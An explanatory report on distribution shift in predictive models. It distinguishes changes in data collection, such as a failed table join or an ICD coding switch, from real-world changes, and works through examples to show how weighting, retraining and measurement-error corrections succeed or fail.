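# Distribution shift from changed data collection and from changes in the real world

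## Two reasons why a model's input data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. Hospitals use such models to estimate who will develop sepsis, and lenders use them to estimate who will default. The estimates rest on the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. That assumption can fail because the cases have changed or because somebody has changed how they are recorded, even if the people or things being recorded are the same.

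A music-streaming service might use a model to predict which subscribers will cancel, with counts of recent listening among its inputs. If those counts fall one week, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible cause. The service builds the counts by joining a table of users to a table of listening events. If mismatched identifiers make the join fail for some users, the software writes a zero for each of them. Those subscribers listen as much as before and are no more likely to cancel, but their records now match those of people who have lost interest.

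### Notation

A *predictor* is a trained model that maps recorded features to an estimate of an outcome. X stands for the *true features*, the actual state of the person or thing described (how much someone really listened), and Y for the outcome (whether they left). X* stands for the *recorded features*, which are all that the predictor receives. Between X and X* lies the *collection process*: instruments, forms, vendors, table joins, unit conversions, rules for filling in blanks. The same true state can give rise to different records, so the collection process is a probability distribution, P(X*|X), and the whole arrangement is a product:

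P(X, Y, X*) = P(X, Y) × P(X*|X)

A *real-world change* alters P(X, Y). A *collection change* alters P(X*|X) while the people or things described stay as they were. When subscribers listen less, P(X, Y) moves and the share who leave goes up; when the join fails, P(X*|X) moves and that share stays put. Nobody at the service sees X, however. What the service can see, once it knows who left, is the product added up over all the true states that could lie behind each record:

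P(X*, Y) = Σ P(X, Y) × P(X*|X), summed over the values of X

A change in either factor can move the left-hand side.

The product is valid only if recording depends on the true features and not also on the outcome. This condition often fails in hospital data. If nurses take more readings from patients who look likely to die, the collection process is P(X*|X, Y), and a change in nursing routine can alter the link between readings and deaths in ways the product does not cover.

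Outcomes go through a collection process too. Leest and colleagues write it as P(Y*|Y), where Y* is the recorded outcome, but set it aside because, for a predictor already in use, it affects only the measurement of performance. That is reasonable for their purpose, but when the process changes, anyone who retrains on the new labels will build the change into the next predictor. Such changes can be large. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, a catalogue of shifts for clinicians by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites research on what happened when the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. The most likely explanation is that milder cases had started to receive the code.

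### What the standard names leave out

Machine learning's own vocabulary for shifts predates most of the work on data collection. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume of papers edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, defined dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test. Three special cases have become standard.

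Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the chance of each outcome given the inputs stays fixed, as when a predictor trained on younger patients is used on older ones. Under *label shift*, or prevalence shift, the frequency of outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs given each outcome stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Under *concept shift*, the chance of an outcome given the same inputs changes, for instance after a new treatment is introduced. Some authors also require the distribution of inputs to stay fixed under concept shift.

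Papers that use these terms generally write X for whatever reaches the model, which is X* in the notation above. The terms therefore identify which distribution changed in the recorded data, but not why. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) objects to this because a change in the chance of the outcome given the inputs can come from an altered disease mechanism, a shift in some unmeasured common cause, or selection of the cases, and each calls for a different response. For example, the paper on *dashi*, a software library for finding shifts in health data (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), uses "covariate shift" for a break at the end of 2014 in the texts of emergency calls in the Valencian region of Spain, although it attributes the break to new protocols and a new storage system.

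A collection change can take any of the three forms. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a case that shows two of them. At a regional US healthcare provider, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, while public figures put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider had not been told. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded vaccination rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

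The statistical name for the change depends on whether the database distinguishes "unvaccinated" from "unknown". If every record has a flag for this, the new form produces covariate shift, because unknowns become rarer but the risk for patients with the same flag and value doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues prove this for gaps that occur at random or depend only on fully recorded features.

Without the flag, a zero covers both the unvaccinated and the people nobody asked. The risk attached to a zero is then an average:

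P(Y|X* = 0) = w × P(Y|vaccinated) + (1 − w) × P(Y|unvaccinated)

The share of vaccinated people among those recorded as zero is w. If the tested adults had been vaccinated at the regional rate, w was between 59% and 84%. A thorough intake form would move w towards 0%. The risk among people recorded as zero would then change even though vaccination protects people as well as before, so the recorded data show concept shift. The failed join at the streaming service also causes concept shift, but in the other direction, by mixing active listeners with the truly inactive. Zhou and colleagues show that unflagged missing values fit neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption, which rules out corrections that depend on either.

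Label shift is the easiest to produce. If a disease registry starts to enrol two healthy people for each patient instead of one, the recorded prevalence changes but the distribution of features within each group stays the same. Changes in recording practice can have much the same effect. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in October 2015. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found little change in seven of eight categories of mental illness across ten health systems, but a spurious fall in recorded psychosis, probably because the search terms in the software that clinicians use to pick a diagnosis pointed to different codes. If the cases that dropped out were a random sample of all cases, the change would be very close to label shift for a model that predicts psychosis diagnoses.

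### Kinds of collection change

The idea has several names. The 2009 collection treats "domain shift" as a separate category from covariate shift, and Kellis, in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for students of medical machine learning, uses the term for changes in how features are derived. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a change of domain as a change in the measurement system or in the description of a feature. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, use the term "measurement shift". Their practical test for it is whether restoring the old features is enough to restore performance, without learning new ones. They contrast it with concept shift, where the features that define a category have changed.

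Changes in diagnostic coding are perhaps the best documented, because they happen on a known date. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) followed the insurance claims of more than 18 million privately insured Americans across the switch between ICD revisions. They found instantaneous jumps or drops of 20% or more in some diagnostic categories, whereas actual rates of illness do not change that abruptly across a whole country. Translating the new codes back into the old ones only partly solves the problem, because, as Kellis points out, the two revisions do not map one to one.

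The table also draws on Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, for the sampling rule.

| What changes | Example | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A high-sensitivity troponin test comes back positive in many conditions, where the older test did so almost only after a heart attack (Finlayson and colleagues) | The patient's heart |
| Unit or code | Hospitals switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 (Ellis and colleagues) | The illnesses |
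| Missing field | An intake form starts to ask about vaccination (Zhou and colleagues) | Who has had the vaccine |
| Stale data | A broken pipeline supplies an old snapshot of users' activity (Leest and colleagues) | What users are doing now |
| Sampling rule | Quality control discards noisy scans (Castro and colleagues) | The patients who come for a scan |
| Outcome definition | Sepsis-3 replaces Sepsis-2, and markers of organ dysfunction replace markers of inflammation (Butler and colleagues) | The patients' condition |

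A sampling rule fits the notation if "no record" counts as a possible value of X*. The outcome definition belongs to P(Y*|Y) rather than P(X*|X). It also differs from the others because a predictor trained on Sepsis-2 labels may still estimate Sepsis-2 well, even though the hospital now wants an estimate of something else.

### The taxonomy of Castro, Walker and Glocker

In medical imaging, the difference between a patient's body and an image of it is hard to overlook, and Castro and colleagues built it into their classification. They treat the patient's anatomy as an unobserved variable and the scan as an imperfect measurement of it. They call the anatomy Z and the image X; this report calls them X and X*, respectively.

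Their classification also depends on whether the image causes the prediction target or the target causes the image. They call a task *causal* if the target is produced from the image. For example, a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, and would draw a different outline if the scan were digitally altered. A task is *anticausal* if the target causes what appears in the image, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from a photograph of a skin lesion. Editing the photograph would not change the biopsy result.

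| Type of shift | What changes | Nearest general name | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (causal tasks) | P(X) | Covariate shift | Age, diet, genetics | Real world |
| Annotation (causal tasks) | P(Y∣X*) | Concept shift | Trainees label scans in place of senior radiologists | Collection, of outcomes |
| Prevalence (anticausal tasks) | P(Y) | Label shift | A disease is commoner at the new site | Real world |
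| Manifestation (anticausal tasks) | P(X∣Y) | Conditional shift | The disease affects the anatomy differently | Real world |
| Acquisition (either) | P(X*∣X) | Domain shift | New scanner, resolution or protocol | Collection |

The "Source" column is an addition, and the general names match only roughly, as Castro and colleagues warn. They coined new terms because a scheme that leaves out the hidden anatomy can't distinguish some of these cases. For example, a change in how a disease manifests in the body and a change of scanner both alter the images that go with a given diagnosis, and the images and diagnoses alone are not enough to tell which change occurred.

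Several types of shift usually occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer predictor trained on research scans from a powerful 3-tesla magnet, mostly of younger men, and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of other ages, so that both acquisition and population shift. If the training data mix the two settings, the predictor may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* applied the five types to a real model moved between institutions and described all five as relevant. Malignant masses made up 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke, the home institution, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. The study classifies this difference as a prevalence shift, but the iCAD figure almost certainly reflects which cases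 were selected for the dataset, since no clinic sees 447 malignant masses for every two benign ones.

Castro and colleagues treat *sample selection* as a separate category. The training and test cases come from one population, but a filter decides which cases enter the training data. Filtering on anatomy has much the same effect as a population shift, filtering on image quality resembles an acquisition shift, and filtering on diagnosis resembles a prevalence shift. A filter that depends on image and diagnosis together can create associations that do not exist in the population, and these are much harder to undo.

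### Three categories for healthcare data

Butler and colleagues start with a hypothetical case in which a sepsis predictor fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the training data to match the new inputs, but this does not help because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to recalibrate the measurements instead. The framework therefore sorts shifts by source rather than by mathematical form.

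*Population-level* shifts are changes in the patients, such as their age, income or how ill they are. *Exposure, selection and observation* shifts are changes in how institutions treat, admit and record people. For example, a predictor might be trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then given self-reported values. *Definition-level* shifts are changes in what a clinical term means, such as the move to Sepsis-3.

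The population category covers changes in the real world, while observation and definition cover changes in data collection. The middle category includes both kinds, since a hospital might start treating patients earlier, which changes what happens to them, or buy new monitors, which changes only the recorded numbers. Butler and colleagues say that their categories overlap, and access to care appears in two of them, as a feature of the population and as selection bias.

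### Where the division blurs

It can be hard to decide what counts as the true state, because the answer depends on the task. Eastwood and colleagues list changes in weather and lighting among the measurement shifts that trouble self-driving cars. Fog is a real change in the world, but for a system that has to recognise pedestrians it only degrades the picture, so it counts here as a collection change. For a system that has to predict braking distance, wet weather is part of X, so its arrival is a real-world change.

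A change in testing policy is harder to classify. Butler and colleagues discuss what would happen if lung-cancer screening, now offered to people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, were extended to other ages and to people who never smoked. Doctors would find some cancers sooner, and the average weight loss among diagnosed patients would change, since weight loss tends to come with advanced disease. Each record would still be correct, and tumours would grow as before, at least until earlier treatment had an effect. This report classifies such cases by what changed first. If an institution changes its rule for whom to test or record, that is a collection change, even though the predictor then receives data on kinds of people it has seldom seen and may need the same repairs as for a new population. If people change their own behaviour, that is a real-world change. An example from Finlayson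 and colleagues' catalogue is the surge in women seeking genetic tests for breast cancer after Angelina Jolie's disclosure, although its effect on a clinic's data might look just like that of a looser referral rule. Any improvement in health that follows from wider screening is a separate, real-world change.

An epidemic changes both the illnesses people have and how they are recorded. COVID-19 brought new patients with a new disease, and until April 2020 that disease had no ICD-10 code of its own, so hospitals recorded it as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. This report counts such events as two changes on the same date, and labels them "mixed" where nobody has separated the two. In the Valencian emergency calls, the two have been only partly separated. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found that models that predict life-threatening incidents did unusually well on calls from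 2020, whichever years they were trained on. They attribute this to lockdown, a real-world change that reduced the number and variety of routine emergencies and made prediction easier. The wording of the call notes also shifted in March 2020, but they have not found the source of that shift.

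## Theory: how each source breaks a predictor, and why input data alone cannot tell them apart

A team that does not know why its inputs have changed still has to decide whether to trust the predictor, correct it or retrain it. The right choice depends on the cause, as a simplified version of the streaming service shows. The numbers are made up, and the predictor's only feature is whether a subscriber has listened to anything in the past month.

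### One recorded shift with two possible causes

Suppose the service has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 800 are active and 200 inactive. Over the next few months, 5% of the active subscribers and 40% of the inactive ones leave, which makes 40 + 80 = 120 departures, or 12% of all subscribers. The model has learned both rates exactly.

Then the share of subscribers recorded as inactive rises from 20% to 60%. People may be losing interest, in which case 600 subscribers are now inactive and 400 are active. If each group leaves at its old rate, 240 + 20 = 260 people leave. Alternatively, the join may have failed for a random half of subscribers, whose records now show a zero. The zero is correct for those who were already inactive, but 400 of the 800 active subscribers now look inactive too. The number of people who leave is still 120.

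| | Before | Real decline in listening | Failed join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly inactive | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Recorded as inactive | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Departure rate among those recorded as inactive | 40% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Departure rate among those recorded as active | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Departure rate overall | 12% | 26% | 12% |
| Rate the model predicts overall | 12% | 26% | 26% |

After the failed join, the 600 people recorded as inactive include 200 who really are inactive, of whom 80 leave, and 400 regular listeners, of whom 20 leave. In total, 100 of the 600 leave, or 16.7%.

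The model receives the same inputs in both cases, so it predicts 26% in both. This is right if listening has declined, and more than double the true rate if the join has failed. Suppose the service offers a discount to everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. It sends 600 discounts either way. After a real decline, 240 reach people who were going to leave. After the failed join, only 100 do, and 400 of the recipients are regular listeners.

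The model needs no repair after the real decline, because it already gives the right risk for each kind of subscriber. Castro and colleagues describe this type of change as "directly transportable", provided the training data cover the kinds of people who now appear. They add that a model too simple to fit the true relation may still go wrong, and they mention importance weighting as a common remedy.

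### Importance weighting

Reweighting makes the old, labelled reference data resemble the new data. Each reference record's weight is the frequency of its feature values in the new data divided by their frequency in the reference data, so records of a kind that was rare and is now common count for more. A team can retrain on the weighted records, or use them to estimate the existing model's performance before new outcomes arrive.

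In the example, inactive subscribers get a weight of 60/20 = 3 and active ones a weight of 40/80 = 0.5. The weighted number of departures is 3 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 260. This figure is correct after a real decline, but after the failed join it repeats the model's error. Retraining on the weighted records doesn't fix the error, because the weight of 3 applies equally to the 80 inactive subscribers who left and the 120 who stayed, so the departure rate among them remains 40%.

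Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which P(Y|X*) stays the same, but the failed join has lowered it from 40% to 16.7% for anyone recorded as inactive. Leest and colleagues found the same failure when they simulated a broken join in real subscription data.

Some collection changes do satisfy the assumption. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) simulates a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a CT measurement, which depends on both the volume and the dose of contrast agent. If a quality filter discards scans based only on the measurement, the volumes that go with any given measurement stay the same, and weighting works. If patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the training data, a given measurement goes with a smaller tumour than it would in the full population, and weighting by the measurement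 can't correct that.

Weighting has limits even under true covariate shift. It cannot make up for cases missing from the reference data, so no weights will make a dataset of men represent women. It also makes estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate. Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking among participants in the UK Biobank health study, using training and test sets with different age distributions. Weighting improved a linear model but made a more flexible one worse, because the flexible model had already learned the relation at all ages and weighting added only noise.

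### Retraining, and what happens after the repair

Once the service has recorded who left, it can retrain on the new data. After a real decline, retraining changes nothing because the rates are still 5% and 40%. After the failed join, the model learns rates of 5% and 16.7%, and its predictions add up to the correct total of 120 as long as the join stays broken.

The retrained model fails once an engineer repairs the join. The records again show 800 active and 200 inactive subscribers, and the model predicts 40 + 33 = 73 departures, but 120 people leave. It gives truly inactive subscribers a risk of 16.7% instead of 40%, so nobody gets a discount under the 30% rule.

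Retraining is the right response when the risk itself has changed. Suppose a rival launches a cheaper service, and the departure rate among inactive subscribers rises from 40% to 60% while everyone's listening habits stay the same. After this change, known as concept shift, 160 people leave but the old model still predicts 120. A monitor that tracks only the inputs would raise no alarm, because the inputs haven't changed. A retrained model learns the new rate, which remains correct for as long as the rival's offer has the same effect. Retraining can also be sound after a permanent change in data collection, such as a hospital replacing its old blood test with a new one.

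The repaired join shows that better data can make a model worse. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same pattern in simulations of clinical models. They fitted logistic regressions to one set of simulated patients and tested them on another from the same population, varying only how they measured the input. Calibration was perfect when the measurement was equally noisy in both sets, but suffered when the measurement error changed between them.

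When the test measurements were noisier than the training ones, the c-statistic (the chance that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case) fell from 0.745 to 0.655, and the predicted risks were too extreme. When the test measurements were more precise, the c-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the predicted risks were much too close to the average, with a calibration slope of 3.1 instead of the ideal 1. Checking only the ranking would therefore have suggested that the model had improved. Adding a constant error of 0.25 to every test reading made the model overestimate risk but had no apparent effect on the ranking.

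Validating a model in a new hospital usually changes both the patients and the measurement practices at once. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) recommends that validation consider both, because a model may work for new patients but not under new measurement practices.

### Changes that lose information

Some collection changes are easy to reverse. If a clinic's new scales report pounds instead of kilograms, dividing by 2.2046 converts every weight back to kilograms, and the old model works as well as it did before. The same is true whenever different true values always produce different recorded values and somebody knows the rule that connects them.

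If nobody knows the rule, a team can try to infer it from the data. Eastwood and colleagues' method saves histograms of the internal features that a neural network computes from its training images. After a change of camera or scanner, it adjusts the part of the network that computes those features until the new histograms match the saved ones. The method needs no new labels, but the mix of cases must be the same as before. If a team applied the same principle to the real decline in listening, it would push the inactive share back to 20%. About 400 inactive people would then count as active, and the model would predict 120 departures when 260 people were about to leave.

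A zero written over a listening count is harder to deal with. Nothing in the record separates the 400 regular listeners from the 200 inactive subscribers, so no formula can recover the state of an individual. The totals may still be recoverable. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, sets out the method, which comes from epidemiology. Let δ be the share of active people whom the system records as inactive, and ε the share of inactive people whom it records as active. For a feature with two values,

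true inactive share = (recorded inactive share − δ) / (1 − ε − δ)

With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0, a recorded share of 60% gives (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 20%, the correct figure. The same correction works for the people who left. They make up 12% of all subscribers, and 10% of all subscribers both left and were recorded as inactive, so the truly inactive people who left are (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.12) / 0.5 = 8% of all subscribers. Dividing 8% by 20% gives the original risk of 40%. The service therefore has a model it can use once the join works again. Until then, its best estimate for anyone recorded as inactive is still 16.7%.

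The calculation requires the error rates to be correct and to be the same for people who leave and people who stay. A team that believed the join had failed for only a quarter of subscribers would calculate an inactive share of 47%. The team could use the data to rule out some wrong guesses. For example, assuming a failure rate of 70% gives an impossible negative share. The formula breaks down when ε + δ = 1, because the record then carries no information about the true state, as happens when the join fails for everyone and every subscriber appears inactive. When ε + δ is close to 1, the formula still gives an answer, but small sampling errors can make it very inaccurate.

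### Missingness shift

Zhou and colleagues study the case where the error rates are unknown. They define *missingness shift* as a change in the pattern of missing values while the distribution of the true features and outcomes stays the same. In the version they analyse most closely, values go missing at random and are recorded as zeros, with nothing to mark them as missing.

They first show how much damage this can do. Suppose a ward and a clinic both record the same blood pressure, and in the reference data the ward's column is almost complete while the clinic's is almost empty. A linear model will rely on the ward's column. If the ward then stops recording and the clinic starts, the model's error is as large as if it had guessed the average outcome for everyone, even though the blood pressure readings are still in the data.

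The error can be far larger when the effects of two features offset each other. Suppose Y = 10X₁ + X₂ + noise and X₂ = −10X₁ + noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The two effects of X₁ cancel, so Y barely varies. If the X₁ column fills with zeros, the model predicts from X₂ alone, which varies widely. Its mean squared error is then 101, whereas guessing the average would give 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ratio between these two errors has no upper limit.

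One dataset is generally not enough to determine the rate of missing values when they are recorded as zeros. A condition's recorded rate is 25% if half of all people have it and the records miss half of those cases, but also if a quarter have it and the records miss none. Zhou and colleagues point out that a nonzero entry is always genuine, so if the world has not changed, a fall in nonzero entries between two periods gives the share of values that have gone missing since the first.

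At the streaming service, the share of subscribers with nonzero listening records fell from 80% to 40%. The team can reproduce this by setting a random half of the nonzero records in its labelled reference data to zero and retraining. The new model gives people recorded as inactive a risk of 16.7%, which is correct if the join failed, and the team doesn't have to wait for new outcomes. But after a real decline in listening, the same procedure still gives 16.7% when the correct risk is 40%, which is the opposite of the mistake importance weighting makes.

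Zhou and colleagues also tested their corrections on real records from two hospitals, predicting which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours. Whichever hospital the model was transferred from, the uncorrected version ranked patients better than either corrected version. For the transfer from the second hospital to the first, the area under the curve (the c-statistic) was 0.593 without correction and 0.555 and 0.540 with the two corrections. The researchers suggest that the hospitals probably had different patients and that doctors may have decided whom to test based on how ill the patient was, either of which would violate the corrections' assumptions.

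### Why the inputs cannot settle the question

These methods all estimate the current departure rate from the same recorded fact, that 60% of subscribers now appear inactive, but they give different answers because they rest on different assumptions.

| What the team assumes has stayed the same | Estimated departure rate | Estimated risk for those recorded as inactive |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that goes with each record (covariate shift) | 26% | 40% |
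| The records typical of leavers and of stayers (label shift) | 87% | 97% |
| The subscribers themselves (missingness shift) | 12% | 16.7% |

The label-shift figure comes from the original data, in which 67% of the people who left and 14% of those who stayed were inactive. If those two percentages stay fixed, the overall inactive share can reach 60% only if 87% of subscribers are about to leave. Nothing in the inputs contradicts this, and it is far-fetched only because of what people know about music services.

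The point holds for any predictor and any shift. Let P(X) be the distribution of the true features in the reference period, and let Q be any new distribution of the recorded features. Q can arise in at least two ways:

- The world changes and the recording is faithful. The true features now have distribution Q, and X* = X.
- The world stays the same and the recording changes. The true features still have distribution P(X), but the collection process ignores them and draws each record at random from Q, so P(X*|X) = Q(X*).

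Summing over the true states gives X* the distribution Q in both cases. Any statistic computed from X* alone therefore has the same distribution in both, so collecting more samples of X* or applying a better drift detector to them will not distinguish the two cases.

The argument rarely depends on an instrument so strange that it ignores what it measures. For a single continuous measurement, such as body weight, there is always a rule that replaces each value in the old distribution with the value at the same percentile of the new one. If recorded weights rise by two kilograms, either people have become heavier or the scales read two kilograms too high.

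The proof assumes that the true features could take any value that appears in the records. But a living patient cannot have a body temperature of 0 °C, so a column full of such readings must come from the collection process. Knowing how fast the world can change can also help identify the source, as with the overnight jumps in diagnoses when American hospitals switched to ICD-10. Both inferences depend on knowledge from outside the recorded distribution.

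Even if a team knows that the change is real, input data alone may not show what changed. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that different changes in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can produce the same distribution of inputs. Unlimited labelled data from the old population and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one would still not distinguish them. A statistical penalty can make an algorithm select one of these changes, but the penalty then determines which one.

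Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, shows that if a team can assume the recording has not changed, it can sometimes infer the distribution of the true values from the recorded ones. The study concerns cheap air-quality sensors, which a new site might use without an accurate reference instrument. In one example, the sensor reading is twice the pollution level plus random noise that averages zero, so if the readings average 2, the pollution level must average 1. More generally, the readings determine the distribution of pollution if different distributions of pollution always produce different distributions of readings. For a two-valued feature, this requirement is the same as Pearl's condition that ε + δ must not equal 1.

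This inference assumes that the sensor's behaviour has not changed. If ageing had added 2 to every reading, the true average would be 0 and the readings would look the same. Choi notes that ageing and recalibration, among other things, can break this assumption. On real air-quality data, the method improved the coverage of prediction intervals when Choi constructed the shift to keep the sensor's behaviour fixed. In transfers from spring to autumn and from one year to another, the intervals contained the true level much less often than intended. A change in how the sensors respond is one of several possible causes.

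### What later outcomes can rule out

Outcomes add information that the inputs lack. The overall outcome rate is

P(Y) = Σ P(Y|X) × P(X), summed over the values of X

and the collection process for features does not appear in it. A failed join cannot make anyone leave. If the departure rate rises from 12% to 26%, a change in feature collection cannot be the whole cause. It may still be part of the cause, since a join can fail in the same month that listeners lose interest.

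This test works only if the service still records departures as it did before. Hospitals that applied it to sepsis when the Medicare codes changed would have mistaken a new way of coding for a rise in cases. The rule for who enters the data must also stay the same. The change must be larger than chance would produce, which for 1,000 subscribers and a rate of 12% means more than about two percentage points. Finally, the predictions must not influence the outcomes. If the failed join leads the service to send discounts to 400 regular listeners, some of the 20 who would have left may stay, and the recording fault will then have lowered the departure rate.

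The test can show that a collection change is not enough to explain the data, but it cannot show that the world has stayed the same. The failed join would produce a steady departure rate of 12%, but a real change could produce it too. For example, if 600 subscribers really had become inactive and a cheaper subscription had reduced the departure rate among inactive people to 16.7%, every recorded number would match the failed-join column of the first table, including the outcomes.

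Departure rates within each recorded group can sometimes rule out a recording fault as the only change. If the original records were accurate, a fault unrelated to who leaves can only mix active and inactive people together, so the departure rate in any recorded group must stay between their original rates of 5% and 40%. If half the people recorded as inactive leave, something else has changed, even if the overall rate is still 12%.

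Outcomes often arrive too late to guide the first decision. Leest and colleagues note that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting a loan. Until outcomes arrive, a team needs evidence about the collection process itself, or evidence about the world from another source.

### Evidence about the collection process

Version logs are the easiest place to start. They list software releases, new suppliers, recalibrated instruments and revised forms. Castro and colleagues' first recommendation for imaging studies is to gather this kind of background information. If somebody changed the join on the day the inactive share jumped, a recording fault becomes much more likely. This inference assumes that the log is complete and that nothing else relevant happened that day. But a supplier may change its method without telling anyone, and a busy engineering team makes so many changes that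 one of them will match almost any date.

Software can also record when its own operations fail. Leest and colleagues use a join indicator, a flag on each record that shows whether the match succeeded. In the example, it would mark 500 people as unmatched, of whom 400 are active and 100 inactive. Since 60 of them leave, the service could treat them as a separate group with a risk of 12% and keep the old risks of 5% and 40% for everyone else. The flag reveals the fault and lets the service correct much of the resulting error, but it covers only the operations that somebody thought to monitor.

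Paired measurement tests the suspected fault directly by recording the same cases with the old and the new method. The streaming service could pick ten people at random from those recorded as inactive and look up their listening events by hand. All ten will be inactive if the decline is real. If the failed join caused it, two-thirds of the people recorded as inactive are regular listeners, and the chance of finding no regular listeners among the ten is about 1 in 59,000.

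The comparison is valid if the cases are typical, their true state does not change between the two recordings, and neither recording affects the other. It also has to include people recorded as inactive. The failed join never makes an inactive person look active, so checking only people recorded as active would find no errors.

A paired sample can supply the error rates for Pearl's formula, and Pearl suggests retesting part of the population to get one. *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (2021) explains that without information about how the accurate and inaccurate versions of a variable are related, an analyst has to rely on assumptions. It also warns that error in one variable can distort the estimated effects of other variables that have no error.

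Pearl recommends estimating how often each true state leads to each record, because this is more likely to hold elsewhere than how often each record reflects each true state. At the streaming service, one in three people recorded as inactive really is inactive. If the real inactive share rose to 60% while the join was still broken, the system would record 800 people as inactive, and three in four of them really would be. The join's failure rate would still be 50%.

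When the old method or the original cases are no longer available, a fixed reference object can take their place. Radiology departments scan a phantom, an object of known composition, and a laboratory can test a stored sample of known concentration. If the reading changes while the object stays the same, the instrument has changed. The object must be stable and go through the same process as ordinary cases. A streaming service could create a test account that plays ten songs a day, but if the account's identifier were in the format that still matched, the account would look normal while the join failed for half the real subscribers.

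### Evidence about the world

A negative control is a variable that the suspected fault cannot affect but a real change would probably move. The service might use the total amount of audio its servers send out, which network equipment measures without using the table of users. If the number of active listeners had really fallen from 800 to 400, traffic should have dropped by about half. If traffic has held steady, the join is the more likely explanation.

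Both parts of the definition are assumptions. The network meter must not depend on the broken table, and a real loss of interest must show up in the traffic. If the remaining 400 listeners have started to leave music on all day, traffic could stay level through a real decline. An unchanged control is therefore evidence against a real change only if there is good reason to think that such a change would have affected it. A control that does move shows a real change but doesn't rule out a fault as well. If traffic drops by a tenth when the recorded number of active listeners has halved, there has probably been both a real decline and a fault.

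Several imperfect records of the same hidden state can be more useful than a single control. Pearl explains that in linear models, if three measurements have independent errors, their correlations alone are enough to work out how much of the variation in each reflects the hidden state. Suppose play counts, app openings and data use per subscriber normally rise and fall together. If play counts stop matching the other two, which still match each other, the fault is probably in the play counts. If people really listen less, all three should fall and stay correlated.

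Kuroki and Pearl (2014) extended this line of work to causal questions in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*. They derived conditions under which an analyst can use proxies for an unmeasured variable to remove bias from an estimated causal effect, in some cases without an external validation study. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) describes their result for two independent proxies and proves that the effect can be identified under a weaker condition.

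Both results show that extra measurements can replace knowledge of the error rates, but only under assumptions about how the errors are related. Neither result is a test for the source of a shift. In a data pipeline, the assumption most likely to fail is that the errors are independent. If play counts and app openings both pass through the same table of users, one failed join will corrupt both, and the two faulty records will agree.

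### Sudden and gradual shifts

A common rule of thumb is that sudden shifts come from changes in data collection and gradual ones from changes in the real world. This has some basis, since a new form or software release takes effect on a particular day, whereas populations age and habits change over years.

Many collection changes are gradual, though. Ageing sensors drift slowly. When a new scanner spreads slowly through a hospital group, each site switches in a day, but the average over all sites shifts for months. A join can also fail gradually, for instance if it rejects only accounts with a new type of identifier, whose share grows as new subscribers sign up.

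The world can change abruptly as well. Lockdowns in March 2020, which probably explain part of the shift in the Valencian emergency calls, changed people's behaviour within days. A rival's price cut or a power failure could change a company's data just as quickly. Sudden changes also can't always be told apart from gradual ones, because in monthly totals a change that took three weeks looks the same as one that took an hour.

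The exact timing of a shift is more informative than its speed. The jumps in American diagnoses suggest an effect of the ICD-10 codes mainly because they coincide with the date of the switch. A staggered introduction provides a stronger test. If ten hospitals adopt a new scanner in ten different months and the recorded data shift at each hospital in the month it switches, a real change in the patients could explain the pattern only if it followed the same schedule.

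## Experiments on identifying the source of a shift

Researchers who create a shift themselves know its cause, so they can check whether a method identifies it. Many have instead tested whether a method can detect that anything has changed, which is easier.

### Detecting a shift

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared ways to detect a shift without labels. They altered either the images or the mix of classes in two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. Each detector then tested whether the altered data came from the same distribution as the originals. Statistical tests lose power when data have many dimensions, so most of the detectors first reduced each image to a few numbers and compared those.

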